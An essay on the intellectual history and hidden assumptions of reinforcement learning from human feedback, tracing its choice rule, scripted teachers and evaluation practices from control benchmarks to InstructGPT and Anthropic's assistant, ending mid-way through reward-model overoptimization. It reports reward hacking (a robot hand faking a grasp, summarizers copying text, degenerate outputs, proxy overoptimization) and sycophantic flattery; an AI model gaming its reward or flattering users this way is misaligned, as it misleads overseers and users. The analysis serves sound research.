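The rule that RLHF uses to turn scores into choices is older than any of its robots. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in a statistics journal in 1952, as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a more general version called Boltzmann rationality, which covers any number of options:

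$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\big)$$

The chance that a person chooses option $c$ rises exponentially with its expected utility, which is how good the person expects the option to be. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, the rule satisfies an axiom from the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. The axiom constrains even a dataset made up entirely of pairs. If a labeler prefers answer A to B 73 percent of the time, and B to C equally often, the odds are 2.7 to 1 for each pair. The odds for A over C must then be 2.7 × 2.7, or 7.3 to 1, which is 88 percent. But a labeler who prefers A to B for its accuracy and B to C for its warmth might prefer A to C at a rate far from 88 percent. In that case the model would be wrong about the labeler, whether the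 options were essays or walking robots.

The rule rests on rational choice theory, the idea in economics that people act to satisfy their preferences as well as they can. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences obey certain axioms of consistency, the person acts as if maximizing the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Economists can then infer preferences from choices, an approach known as revealed preference.

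Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the resulting outlook in AI "preferentist" and break it into four theses:

- People approximately maximize the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- To be a rational agent is to maximize expected utility.
- An AI system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- An AI system aligned with many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

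They describe these views as a cluster and say that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. RLHF is one example, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goal from their actions, relies on the same picture of human choice.

The best evidence for an economic origin comes from fields that never depended on simulated robot control. Recommender systems choose which videos or products to show people, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many papers on them treat whatever a user is most likely to engage with as what that user finds most rewarding. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also trace RLHF to revealed preference theory. They cite the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict people's film ratings, as one of the theory's early uses in machine learning. If researchers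 had developed RLHF on text from the beginning, they would probably have used the same choice rule.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the premise. People depart from rational choice in systematic ways, for example by reacting to how a question is framed, and a model of random error can't represent that. Some options also can't be compared on a common scale. A person choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a richer country without political freedom might neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them, but a utility function has to rank one above the other or assign them equal value.

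One of their objections does concern reinforcement learning's return, which adds up rewards that each depend only on the current state and action. A sum like this can't easily express the wish to keep a promise, because whether an action keeps a promise depends on something that happened earlier. Designers would have to include that history in the description of each state. The sum over time came from the sequential tasks of reinforcement learning, and Bradley and Terry's rule doesn't require it. The standard language-model version mostly leaves it out, since the reward model scores each answer as a whole.

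Zhi-Xuan and colleagues know that the method was developed on what they call "classical control problems", but they don't treat this as the cause of its faults. Still, their view of when reward learning is appropriate is close to the warning about moving from control to language. They accept a single reward score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or solving math homework, where people are willing to trade values off against each other. For a general-purpose assistant, they think developers should replace preferences with standards suited to the assistant's role. Walking is a narrow task by this test, so even if the premise came from economics, it could work well on control benchmarks for years.

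The economic account has continued to attract support. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adopts the term "preferentist" and connects value alignment to economists' reliance on expected utility. It also says that training methods treat preferences as unchanging and the same for everyone, a problem it calls "widely recognized". On this account, even the assumption that preferences are stable is part of a general way of thinking about preferences.

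Lambert and colleagues would accept most of this history. Their timeline runs from a 1662 French logic textbook, which advised readers to weigh how likely a good or evil is as well as how large, through Jeremy Bentham's attempt to calculate pleasures and pains, to von Neumann and Morgenstern. In their account, the premise that all preferences can be measured comes from that tradition and not from control. They disagree with Zhi-Xuan's group about which step caused the problem. Lambert and colleagues blame the use of methods built for clear goals on goals that aren't clear, while Zhi-Xuan's group thinks preferences were already a poor stand-in for values.

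### Shortcuts that people knew they were taking

A third position is that these simplifications were deliberate and worked well enough to justify their drawbacks. The benchmark builders chose them mainly for speed and easy grading. Lee and colleagues gave each simulated teacher only one fault so that they could measure its effect separately, and acknowledged that perhaps none of these teachers matched a real person. They also fitted the Bradley-Terry model without including information about the kind of errors the teacher made, and warned that the inferred preferences could be wrong as a result.

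Mathematics also helps explain why a wrong model of the labeler can still train an agent well. Suppose a labeler's choices follow the cumulative normal curve that Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli used in 2012. The labeler then prefers the better option 84 percent of the time when the true scores differ by 1, and 98 percent of the time when they differ by 2. A reward model that assumes the Bradley-Terry curve will estimate these gaps as about 1.7 and 3.8. Both estimates are wrong, and they are inconsistent, since two steps of 1.7 make only 3.4. But the better option still scores higher each time. If the labeler compares every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank all the options correctly, and an agent that only has to find the best one will find it.

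In experiments by Lee and colleagues, clean labels mattered more than a correct model of the labeler. The algorithms they tested learned fairly efficiently from the scripted teacher, even though it never errs and the Bradley-Terry model therefore misdescribes it. The same algorithms often did poorly with a simulated teacher that chose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, because that teacher gave more wrong answers.

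The argument holds only if the labeler is more likely to choose an option when its true score is higher. Suppose one answer is worth 3 and another 2, but the labeler unknowingly gives the second a bonus of 1.5 for sounding confident. The labeler then compares 3 with 3.5 and picks the worse answer 62 percent of the time. Collecting more of these labels makes the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order.

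A correct ranking can also be insufficient when results vary. In an example from Casper and colleagues, evaluators always value one kind of action at 1. They value another kind at 10 on 40 percent of occasions, but overlook its value on the rest and score it 0. The second kind averages 4 even by the evaluators' own scores, but it loses 60 percent of the comparisons, so a system trained on those comparisons will learn to prefer the first.

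Replacing the simple model with a more realistic one creates its own problems. Casper and colleagues note that wrong assumptions about how people decide can distort what a system infers, but modeling people's irrationality can make the reward harder to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss an extreme version of this difficulty. If a model allows for any kind of human error, a person's behavior fits the theory that they are pursuing their goals about as well as the theory that they are consistently working against them. They propose assuming that people use limited time and attention sensibly, which rules out the stranger theories. They also grant that reward functions are useful in practice because they are compact.

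Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, has defended RLHF on similar grounds. Casper and colleagues quote him calling it a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder alignment problems. That is a reasonable defense of the people who developed the method, but it applies less to those who came later, because a caveat in a robotics paper protects a chatbot's users only if the chatbot's developers read and act on it.

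### A catalog of faults that doesn't blame control

The fullest list of RLHF's problems offers limited support for any one view. Casper and colleagues sort the problems by where they arise: in the human feedback, the reward model, the policy, or the joint training of the last two. They call a problem tractable if better methods could address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer RLHF. They don't attribute any of the problems to RLHF's origins in control, and they mention control tasks among its successes.

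Many of the problems the survey lists would exist wherever researchers had developed the method. For instance, people struggle to evaluate difficult work. In one experiment it cites, evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with unlimited time. The survey also lists the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object, as an example of evaluators who can't see everything that matters. That failure happened on a simulated robot, so moving to language can't have caused it.

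The survey comes closest to the inheritance argument in an appendix about notation. Researchers usually write the feedback process as

$$y_i = f(\mathcal{H}, x_i, \epsilon_i)$$

where a single human $\mathcal{H}$, with a fixed reward function, looks at an example $x_i$ and gives an answer $y_i$, subject to random noise $\epsilon_i$. Casper and colleagues say that their version of this framework comes partly from the 2017 paper, and they list what is wrong with it. There are many humans, a reward function can't fully represent their values, and their answers depend on context. Slightly abbreviated, their replacement is

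$$y_i = f\big(v(\pi_\theta, x_i),\, \mathcal{H}_j,\, c_i\big)$$

In the new formula, $\mathcal{H}_j$ is one person from a varied group, $c_i$ is the context, and $v$ determines what that person sees of the model $\pi_\theta$ and its output. With the noise set to zero, the old formula exactly describes a scripted teacher, which has one reward function, receives the whole segment, and has no changes of mood. Casper and colleagues don't make this connection, and a researcher who had never seen a benchmark might well have written the same formula for simplicity.

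The overlap in authorship suggests that these positions are less opposed than they look. Thomas Krendl Gilbert helped write the history with Lambert, Micah Carroll worked on the critique of preferences, and Anca Dragan worked on B-Pref. All three also helped write the survey.

### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the dispute is about how each assumption reached language-model training, and the answer may differ among the three. An idea can begin in economics and still reach AI companies through robotics research. The assumption that labelers are rational has the clearest roots in economics and statistics, since the choice rule predates the benchmarks by decades. The assumption of a known ground truth is the most likely to have come from control. Economists developed revealed preference theory because they can't look up what a person wants, whereas a researcher using a benchmark can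 print the score. The history of the fixed-environment assumption is ambiguous, because Bellman's equation needs stable rewards, but a utility function fitted to past choices also predicts future ones only if tastes don't change.

People also mean different things by an "unexamined" assumption. Researchers may have mentioned it as a limitation, tested what happens when it fails, or changed their methods as a result. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) allowed for random mistakes by labelers, so it clearly considered their rationality, but its tests of design choices all used a teacher whose standards never changed. The assumption that preferences are stable is now widely recognized as a problem, but most training still relies on it.

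The hardest claim to establish is that an inherited assumption caused harm. If a chatbot flatters its users, the labelers may have preferred flattery, the reward model may have predicted their preferences wrongly, or training may have optimized too strongly against a mostly accurate reward model. To trace the flattery to an assumption, developers would have to drop that assumption, keep everything else the same, and get a chatbot that flatters less.

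## What changed in the move to language models

In five papers published between 2018 and 2022, researchers extended preference learning from Atari games to chatbots, and each team had to decide which parts of the older method to keep. Those decisions help show which assumptions came through control work. A second group of papers, on translation, summarization and dialogue, is a useful comparison because its researchers started with language and ran into many of the same problems.

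### A plan drawn from games

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set out a research plan for tasks that have no programmed score, from ordering food to running a business. Under the plan, agents trained on a learned reward also help the user judge work that is too hard to judge alone. For example, a user training an agent to write fantasy novels might have other agents summarize the plot and assess how the characters develop.

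Leike and colleagues collected no new labels for their plan. Their main evidence came from the 2018 Atari study and depended on the games' true scores. One set of graphs compared the learned reward with the true score in nine games. The two matched well in BeamRider, Hero and Qbert, and poorly in Breakout, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge. Another graph followed a new agent trained on a reward model that no longer received feedback. The predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed, so Leike and colleagues wanted users to keep giving feedback throughout training.

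Nobody could draw either graph for a fantasy novel, so the plan substituted a test of the reward model on feedback held back from training. That test measures how well the model predicts the user's judgments, but not whether those judgments are good.

Leike and colleagues explicitly assumed that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy" and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They also limited their plan to one agent and one user, and set aside how to combine different people's preferences. They therefore stated a weak form of the ground-truth assumption, in which the right answer exists in one user's intentions. Companies that later pooled the answers of dozens of contractors went beyond what the plan covered.

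### Labelers who rewarded copying

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were the first of the five teams to train a language model. They worked at OpenAI with a version of GPT-2 and gave it four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book in a happy or a vividly descriptive style. The others were to summarize news articles and posts from the website Reddit. Labelers saw four outputs at a time and picked the best, which saved them from rereading a long prompt for every pair. The reward model therefore needed a version of the Bradley-Terry rule for four options:

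$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_0} + e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3}}$$

If the scores are 3, 2, 2 and 1, the chance that the labeler picks the first output is 53 percent.

The team also kept the scripted teacher from the control benchmarks. To test the method on a known reward, they trained a classifier to recognize positive Amazon reviews and built a mock labeler that always picked the text the classifier scored highest. With 20,000 to 60,000 of the mock labeler's answers, the language model did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's score. But when people compared the results, 77 percent of the time they preferred text from a model trained on 5,000 human labels. What makes a product review positive is evidently a poor guide to what makes a passage in a story happy. The comparison favored the human-trained model, however, because the judges came from the same labeling company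 as the people who had labeled its training data.

On the style tasks, people preferred the model trained with 5,000 labels to the original 88 percent of the time for happy text and 86 percent for descriptive text. Summarization used up to 60,000 labels, and its results looked even better at first. Labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of the Reddit posts and 84 percent of the news articles.

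The model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time on news. A trivial program that copied the first three sentences beat the trained model in 55 percent of comparisons on Reddit and 60 percent on news.

Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for why labelers preferred copied text. Their instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, the copying model was accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, while a model trained to imitate human summaries was accurate on 8 and 19. But accuracy doesn't explain why labelers also preferred copied text to summaries written by people. The researchers also suggested that some labelers may have been checking for copying because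 it is quick. They concluded that what the labelers had judged didn't match the quality they wanted.

A scripted teacher could not have exposed this problem, because its standard and the researcher's can't come apart.

### From continuous labeling to batches

For summarization, the 2019 team followed the 2017 practice of collecting labels while the model trained. It retrained the reward model 19 times and paused training whenever the labels fell behind. People preferred the resulting summaries to those from a model trained with every label collected at the start roughly two-thirds of the time, although the team warned that differences between single runs could be noise.

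Ziegler and colleagues decided to give up online data collection, in which people label outputs while the models are training. A fault in labeling, reward modeling or language model training could spoil the whole run, and each part was hard to debug while the others were changing. By the time the labeling company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have been trained on that person's answers. They planned to switch to batches: collect labels, train the reward model, freeze it, train the language model, and then collect labels on the new outputs.

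An earlier version of the labeling had asked for ratings from 1 to 10. The team saw those ratings drift during training as labelers got used to better outputs. The dog trainers' standards had shifted in a similar way as the dog improved. The team then had labelers choose among outputs, which avoided some of the problem, but it moved to batches because of software and quality control.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues made the switch in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They focused on Reddit posts, went back to comparing two outputs at a time, and released 64,832 comparisons. They trained the labelers closely, with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback, and monitored how often labelers agreed with researchers.

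This appears to have changed how labelers judged copying. In 2019, labelers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to its human-written summary 97 percent of the time. In 2020, simple copying did poorly with labelers on the same collection of posts. Neither result involved a trained model, so a better model can't explain the difference. The newer study also filtered the posts and used shorter summaries, which may have contributed. The trained model's behavior is harder to interpret because it began from a model that already imitated human summaries, and in the 2019 experiments, that starting point alone had greatly reduced copying.

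The 2020 paper also defined its "ground-truth task", which was to write summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". Labelers did the comparisons because the researchers didn't have time. This put the labelers in much the same position as the contractors who had followed written instructions about walking robots, but the ground truth was now the researchers' opinion instead of a line of code. Stiennon and colleagues thought this acceptable for summaries. They wrote that for tasks on which people disagree about what is right, researchers' labels probably shouldn't be the gold standard, and affected groups should help define good behavior.

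"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" measured success by how often people preferred a model's summary to the one written by the post's author. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human feedback won 61 percent of the time, while a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries won 43 percent. Longer summaries accounted for about five percentage points of the larger feedback-trained model's win rate. When the researchers optimized too strongly against an early reward model, it eventually gave higher scores to summaries that people liked less. The same failure had occurred in Atari when the reward model was frozen, and detecting it here took a new round of human comparisons.

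### Instructions and open conversation

By 2022 the tasks had become much broader. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained InstructGPT on requests from OpenAI's customers, such as one for a story about a bear at the beach. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent because each answer appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as if they were separate judgments, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. The team solved this by processing all the pairs from one ranking together.

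The main measure of success was again human preference. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85 percent of the time. The researchers tested it on requests from customers whose prompts they had not used in training. Labelers who had supplied no training data gave similar verdicts. The researchers also used automatic tests of truthfulness and toxicity.

Control benchmarks usually use a single score for both training and evaluation, but Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to put helpfulness first when making training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". They acknowledged that their procedure captured the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than any broader idea of human values.

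Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic collected comparisons from whole conversations for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Workers chatted with a model about anything they liked and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In a second task, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply. The team collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm, and mostly let the workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. This was nearly the reverse of the 2020 approach, in which researchers had trained labelers to apply the researchers' standard.

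Over about five weeks, the team gave workers newly trained models roughly once a week and added the resulting comparisons to the data. To separate the benefit of fresher labels from that of having more labels, the researchers trained models on two sets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One set came entirely from the original model, and the other was an even mix from the original and two later stages. Workers clearly preferred the model trained on the mix. This supports the earlier concern about frozen reward models, which the weekly batches addressed without a continuous labeling system.

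Bai and colleagues graded models with Elo ratings based on workers' choices. They also used a check that needed no new comparisons from workers. They split the existing comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the language model and the other to grade it. The two reward models' scores agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the training model gave higher scores than the grading model. The grading model partly replaced the true game score used in 2018. It is a weaker check because both halves came from the same workers, so the two models can make the same mistakes, as the team acknowledged. Workers' ratings also didn't match the reward models' predictions.

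### Simulated raters in translation

Translation researchers had been working on a similar problem called "bandit" learning, in which a system receives a score for the one output it tried and learns nothing about the alternatives. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber wrote in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017) that all the earlier work they knew of, going back to 2015, assumed the system received exactly the score it should maximize. For translation, that score was usually BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with one written by a person, so these researchers also had a scripted teacher with a known ground truth.

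Nguyen and colleagues called this assumption useful but "highly unrealistic" and distorted the scores to resemble human ratings. They rounded the scores to a few levels, as in a five-star scale. They also added noise, estimating its size from people's ratings of 7,200 sentences. In those ratings, a translation averaging 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80. To imitate harsh or generous raters, they raised each score, which was between 0 and 1, to a power. For example, a power of 2 imitates a harsh rater by turning 0.3 into 0.09.

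Noise reduced the improvement from training the most, by about 30 percent at the level found in human ratings, while moderate harshness or generosity made little difference. B-Pref, the robot benchmark with error-prone teachers, came four years later.

The simulated rater probably arose independently in translation. The paper by Nguyen's team appeared a month after the 2017 robot paper and doesn't cite it, and the bandit work it builds on is older than both. The team had the familiar motive of testing an algorithm without a "full, costly user study". It is less likely that the team worked in complete isolation from control research, since Akrour and Wilson had used simulated experts on control tasks in 2012, and Nguyen's group cites the study of people training a simulated robot to bake a cake.

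Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, noted that games and text generation both had a clearly specified reward: winning in games and an automatic metric in text generation. Any field with a ready-made score could use it in place of a person, which weakens the case that the ground-truth assumption came from control in particular.

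Kreutzer's team then collected feedback from real people. Fourteen university students compared pairs of German-to-English translations, and 16 rated translations on a five-point scale. The study used 800 translations in all. The researchers trained a reward model on each kind of feedback and used it to improve a translation system that began with a BLEU score of 27.0.

| Feedback behind the reward model | BLEU after training |
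|---|---|
| Simulated ratings | 28.2 |
| Human ratings | 28.1 |
| Simulated comparisons | 27.8 |
| Human comparisons | 27.8 |

The simulation predicted the human results almost exactly. Simulated feedback had been misleading in an earlier project, in which a system learned little from 148,000 star ratings by online shoppers, although simulated ratings had worked in the same domain. Kreutzer and colleagues blamed unreliable ratings. Simulation therefore seems to have been realistic for careful students but not for casual shoppers.

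Ratings also worked better than comparisons, contrary to the advice from robot research, though 800 translations are a small basis for a general rule. The team took its formula for the comparisons directly from the 2017 robot paper, which it cites. By 2018 the two lines of research had begun to mix, and Leike's research plan cites both.

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm, Gao and colleagues learned a reward from human ratings of 2,500 news summaries. People preferred summaries from a system trained on this reward to those from a system trained on ROUGE, an automatic score similar to BLEU. Ziegler and colleagues described the work as concurrent with their own.

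Translation researchers remained critical of the newcomers. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) complains that others had "advertised" learning from pairwise preferences without evaluating how reliable the preferences were. The criticism is unfair to the 2019 and 2020 OpenAI papers, which both measured agreement among labelers, but it is reasonable for the robot experiments.

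### A penalty from control theory

The language-model papers added one component that the 2017 method didn't have. They subtracted points when the trained model drifted away from the model it started as:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\rho$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely as before, the logarithm of that ratio is 2.3, and at β = 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points. Perfect training under this rule would multiply each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. At β = 0.1, if one answer scores half a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 150.

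Ziegler and colleagues showed why they needed a penalty for drifting from the original language model. Without it, a model rewarded for happy text produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The labelers had judged only style, so coherence depended on the penalty. The penalty also kept outputs close to the kind the reward model had seen, which had been one purpose of continuous labeling on robots and games, so it made collecting labels in batches safer.

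The 2019 team credited the idea to Natasha Jaques and her coauthors, who had used it to train a music generator on rules from music theory. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) presents the penalty as an example of KL control, a branch of optimal control theory in which an agent earns reward while staying close to a given policy, and cites work on the subject from 2007. "KL" refers to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average value of the logarithm above. The main addition for language models therefore came from the mathematics of control rather than from work on simulated robots.

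In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained a chatbot on a fixed collection of human conversations, using several rewards extracted from the conversations after they were collected, and then tested the chatbot live with people. Batch learning was thus already in use for dialogue when OpenAI's researchers decided to adopt it.

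Three years later, Bai and colleagues set the penalty's weight to 0.001, so it typically lowered the reward by less than a tenth of a point. They wrote that the penalty might be "wholly unnecessary".

### The method, part by part

The table compares the 2017 method with the four language-model papers. All four papers used Proximal Policy Optimization, a policy-gradient method, as the training algorithm. Policy-gradient methods try out actions and make the better-rewarded ones more likely, an approach that goes back to a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams. For the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues credited research on ranking search results, which they traced back to 1989.

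| Component | Outcome | In the language-model papers | Earliest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice rule | Kept | Extended to the best of four and to rankings | Bradley and Terry (1952) |
| Separate reward model | Kept | Now a language model itself | Search ranking (1989); for agents, Knox and Stone (2008) |
| Policy-gradient training | Kept | Proximal Policy Optimization | Williams (1992) |
| Segments | Changed | Whole answers replaced short clips | Wilson and colleagues (2012) |
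| Continuous labeling | Changed | Tried in 2019, then replaced by batches | For rankings, Akrour and colleagues (2011) |
| Scripted teacher | Dropped | Last used in 2019, as the mock labeler | Akrour and colleagues; Wilson and colleagues (2012) |
| True-score evaluation | Dropped | People compared outputs instead | Knox and Stone (2008) |
| Drift penalty | Added | Weak by 2022 in Anthropic's version | *Sequence Tutor* (2016), from KL control |

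The parts that depended most directly on a programmed score disappeared. If developers still assumed a known ground truth, they did so by treating the judgments of researchers or labelers as the standard.

The assumption about labelers became stricter in one respect, because the formulas in the language-model papers leave out the 2017 method's allowance for random answers. As a result, a single careless answer on an easy pair can have more influence. The omission may have done little harm, since Bai and colleagues found that their reward model's predicted percentages matched workers' actual choices about helpfulness very closely. However, that check measured only how well the model predicted labelers, and a model could have predicted the 2019 labelers' preference for copying just as accurately.

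Later papers kept the 2017 practice of using the reward model's output directly as the agent's reward, a minor choice but the clearest sign of inheritance. For language models, raising an answer's score lead over a rival from 0 to 1 therefore adds as much reward as raising it from 3 to 4, although the first change lifts its chance of being preferred from 50 to 73 percent and the second only from 95 to 98. Bai and colleagues wrote that there was "no good reason" to do this and that they followed earlier work for simplicity. They suspected that penalizing bad answers more heavily might be better.

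### Shared authors and citations

Shared authorship clearly connects all five papers to the 2017 robot paper. Each has at least two of the robot paper's six authors, and all six worked on at least one of the five. Paul Christiano co-wrote all three OpenAI papers, and Jan Leike led the 2018 plan and helped lead the InstructGPT project. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown worked on the robot experiments, then on OpenAI's first language-model study and later on Anthropic's assistant. The translation papers by Nguyen's and Kreutzer's teams share no authors with this group.

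The researchers' own accounts of the method's origins are less consistent. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues traced their reward model to search ranking and called the work on simulated agents "a related line of research". Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that RLHF was originally developed for simple robots and Atari games, and named dialogue and translation as further influences. Several people, including Christiano, worked on both papers, and the method had barely changed between them. Researchers write related-work sections to credit earlier work and show readers where a paper fits, so these sections are weak evidence of what they were thinking when they designed an experiment.

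Having authors in common also doesn't prove that an assumption went unexamined, because the people who had run the robot experiments could bring their caveats to language models as easily as their assumptions.

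## The assumption of a known ground truth

Researchers working on language models had no programmed score to treat as the truth, so they used substitutes, including large reward models, other language models and unit tests. Each substitute let them measure some failures but hid others.

### Dividing by the true reward

Researchers usually score preference learning on a control benchmark by normalized return, which is the preference-trained agent's return divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward. Dividing lets them average over tasks whose returns have different scales. It also keeps a task's difficulty from counting against the method. If an agent can barely open a door even when it trains on the true reward, a low return from training on preferences isn't evidence that the preferences caused the failure.

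The ratio depends on where a task's score happens to start. If the true reward teaches the walker to earn 2,000 points by walking, an agent that has only learned to stand still, for 1,000 points, gets 0.5. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used a version that avoids this by comparing each agent with one that acts at random:

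$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{J_{\text{preferences}} - J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{random}}}$$

$J$ is the average return, so random behavior gets 0 and training on the true reward gets 100.

Neither version measures whether the true reward was worth learning. An agent like the 2017 Ant robot, which walked better after training on human labels, can score above 1. But if people like a behavior that the programmed score doesn't reward, the agent scores below 1, just like an agent that learned badly.

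A high normalized return also doesn't prove that the agent needed the preferences.

### High scores without a reward

Shin and colleagues studied offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded behavior without trying actions itself. They took 17 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection for this research, and replaced every reward with either zero or the dataset's average reward. They trained agents on the altered data and graded them by the true score.

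On many of the datasets, the agents did about as well as before. Ten of the datasets record simulated robots called Hopper and HalfCheetah, and on five of those ten, a constant reward produced a higher average score than the true reward. The differences were mostly small and each result averages only three runs, so the constant reward probably wasn't better. But the agents lost little or nothing by training on it, even though it contained no information about the goal.

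This happens because the algorithm behind the published results imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that led to more reward than expected. If every reward is zero, no action does better than expected, and the algorithm copies them all equally. If the recordings are of an expert, copying them is enough for the robot to perform like an expert, whatever the reward.

This matters for preference learning because a method can get a high normalized score while its reward model learns nothing useful. The table shows the constant reward's score on the same 0-to-100 scale, calculated from the returns Shin and colleagues published, alongside the score for the best of five methods for choosing which segments to ask about.

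| Dataset | Constant reward, no preferences | Best result with preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 13 | 93.5 |
| Hopper, recordings of a mediocre agent | 104 | 93.6 |
| Hopper, recordings of an agent's practice | 108 | 103.5 |

Only the maze result is good evidence of reward learning, though a paper that reported only the last column would appear to show three successes. The maze recordings show an agent traveling between random points, so copying them doesn't take the agent to any particular target. For their main experiments, the researchers kept only five datasets on which uninformative rewards substantially reduced performance.

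The problem is narrower when an agent learns by trial and error, because a constant reward gives it much less information. Clues such as episodes ending early can still reveal the goal.

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, noted that most papers on offline preference learning had tested their algorithms on D4RL. They built new datasets, mainly from simulated robot-arm tasks, and checked them by training agents on the true reward and on three wrong ones: all zeros, random numbers, and the true reward with its sign reversed. On a task called box-close, agents succeeded 93.4 percent of the time with the true reward and less than 1 percent of the time with any wrong one. The results were less clear on other tasks, such as opening a drawer, where agents trained on zeros still succeeded in 26 percent of attempts.

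Established methods did much worse on the new data. With 500 comparisons from a scripted teacher, agents trained with a standard reward model succeeded at box-close 10 percent of the time. Those trained with a more elaborate model built on a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. The new method from Choi and colleagues reached 52 percent. It inserts each new segment into a ranked list, so one answer also determines how the segment compares with many others. On a button-pressing task, it succeeded 79 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the agent trained on the true reward. That is a normalized return of 1.4, so the performance of an agent trained on the true reward isn't an upper limit either.

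In this case, a known ground truth did lead researchers to overlook a problem. Because they could measure every agent's performance exactly, many evidently took a high score as proof that the reward model had worked. Testing this only required training agents on a few wrong rewards, but that test came after the benchmark had been in common use for years.

### A reward model treated as the truth

Overoptimization is the decline in true performance that occurs when a model is trained too heavily against a reward model. To measure it precisely, researchers needed a true score at every stage of training, but collecting that many human judgments was too expensive.

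Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, solved this by defining the truth. They took the reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which had learned from human labels, and called it the gold reward model. The experiment then ran as follows:

1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scored both answers, and the one with the higher score always won. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the team held back a tenth for testing.
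3. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from those comparisons. The paper calls them proxies.
4. The team optimized the language model's answers against a proxy and tracked what the gold model thought of the results.

The gold model has the same role in step 2 as the scripted teacher in a control benchmark, and it also scores the result in step 4.

The team optimized the answers using either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* sampling, which involves no further training. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the team keeps the one the proxy scores highest. They measured how far each method had moved from the original language model using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which the drift penalty is also based on. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, a bound of 3.6 for the best of 100 and 10 for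 the best of 60,000.

In both cases, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constant α describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. Each method has its own pair of constants. As an illustration, suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-*n*:

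| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
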